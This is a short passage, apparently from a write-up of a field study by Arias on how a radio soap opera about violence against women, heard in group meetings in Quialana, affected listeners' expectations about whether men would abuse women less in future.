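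In Quialana, however, people invited to the meeting were more than 0.4 standard deviations more pessimistic than those with the CD about whether the next generation of men would abuse women less. Arias suggests that the broadcast may have made it common knowledge both that violence was widespread and that people ought to reject it, while the soap opera offered no practical way to act on that knowledge. Listeners may also have expected some men to react badly if more women spoke out.
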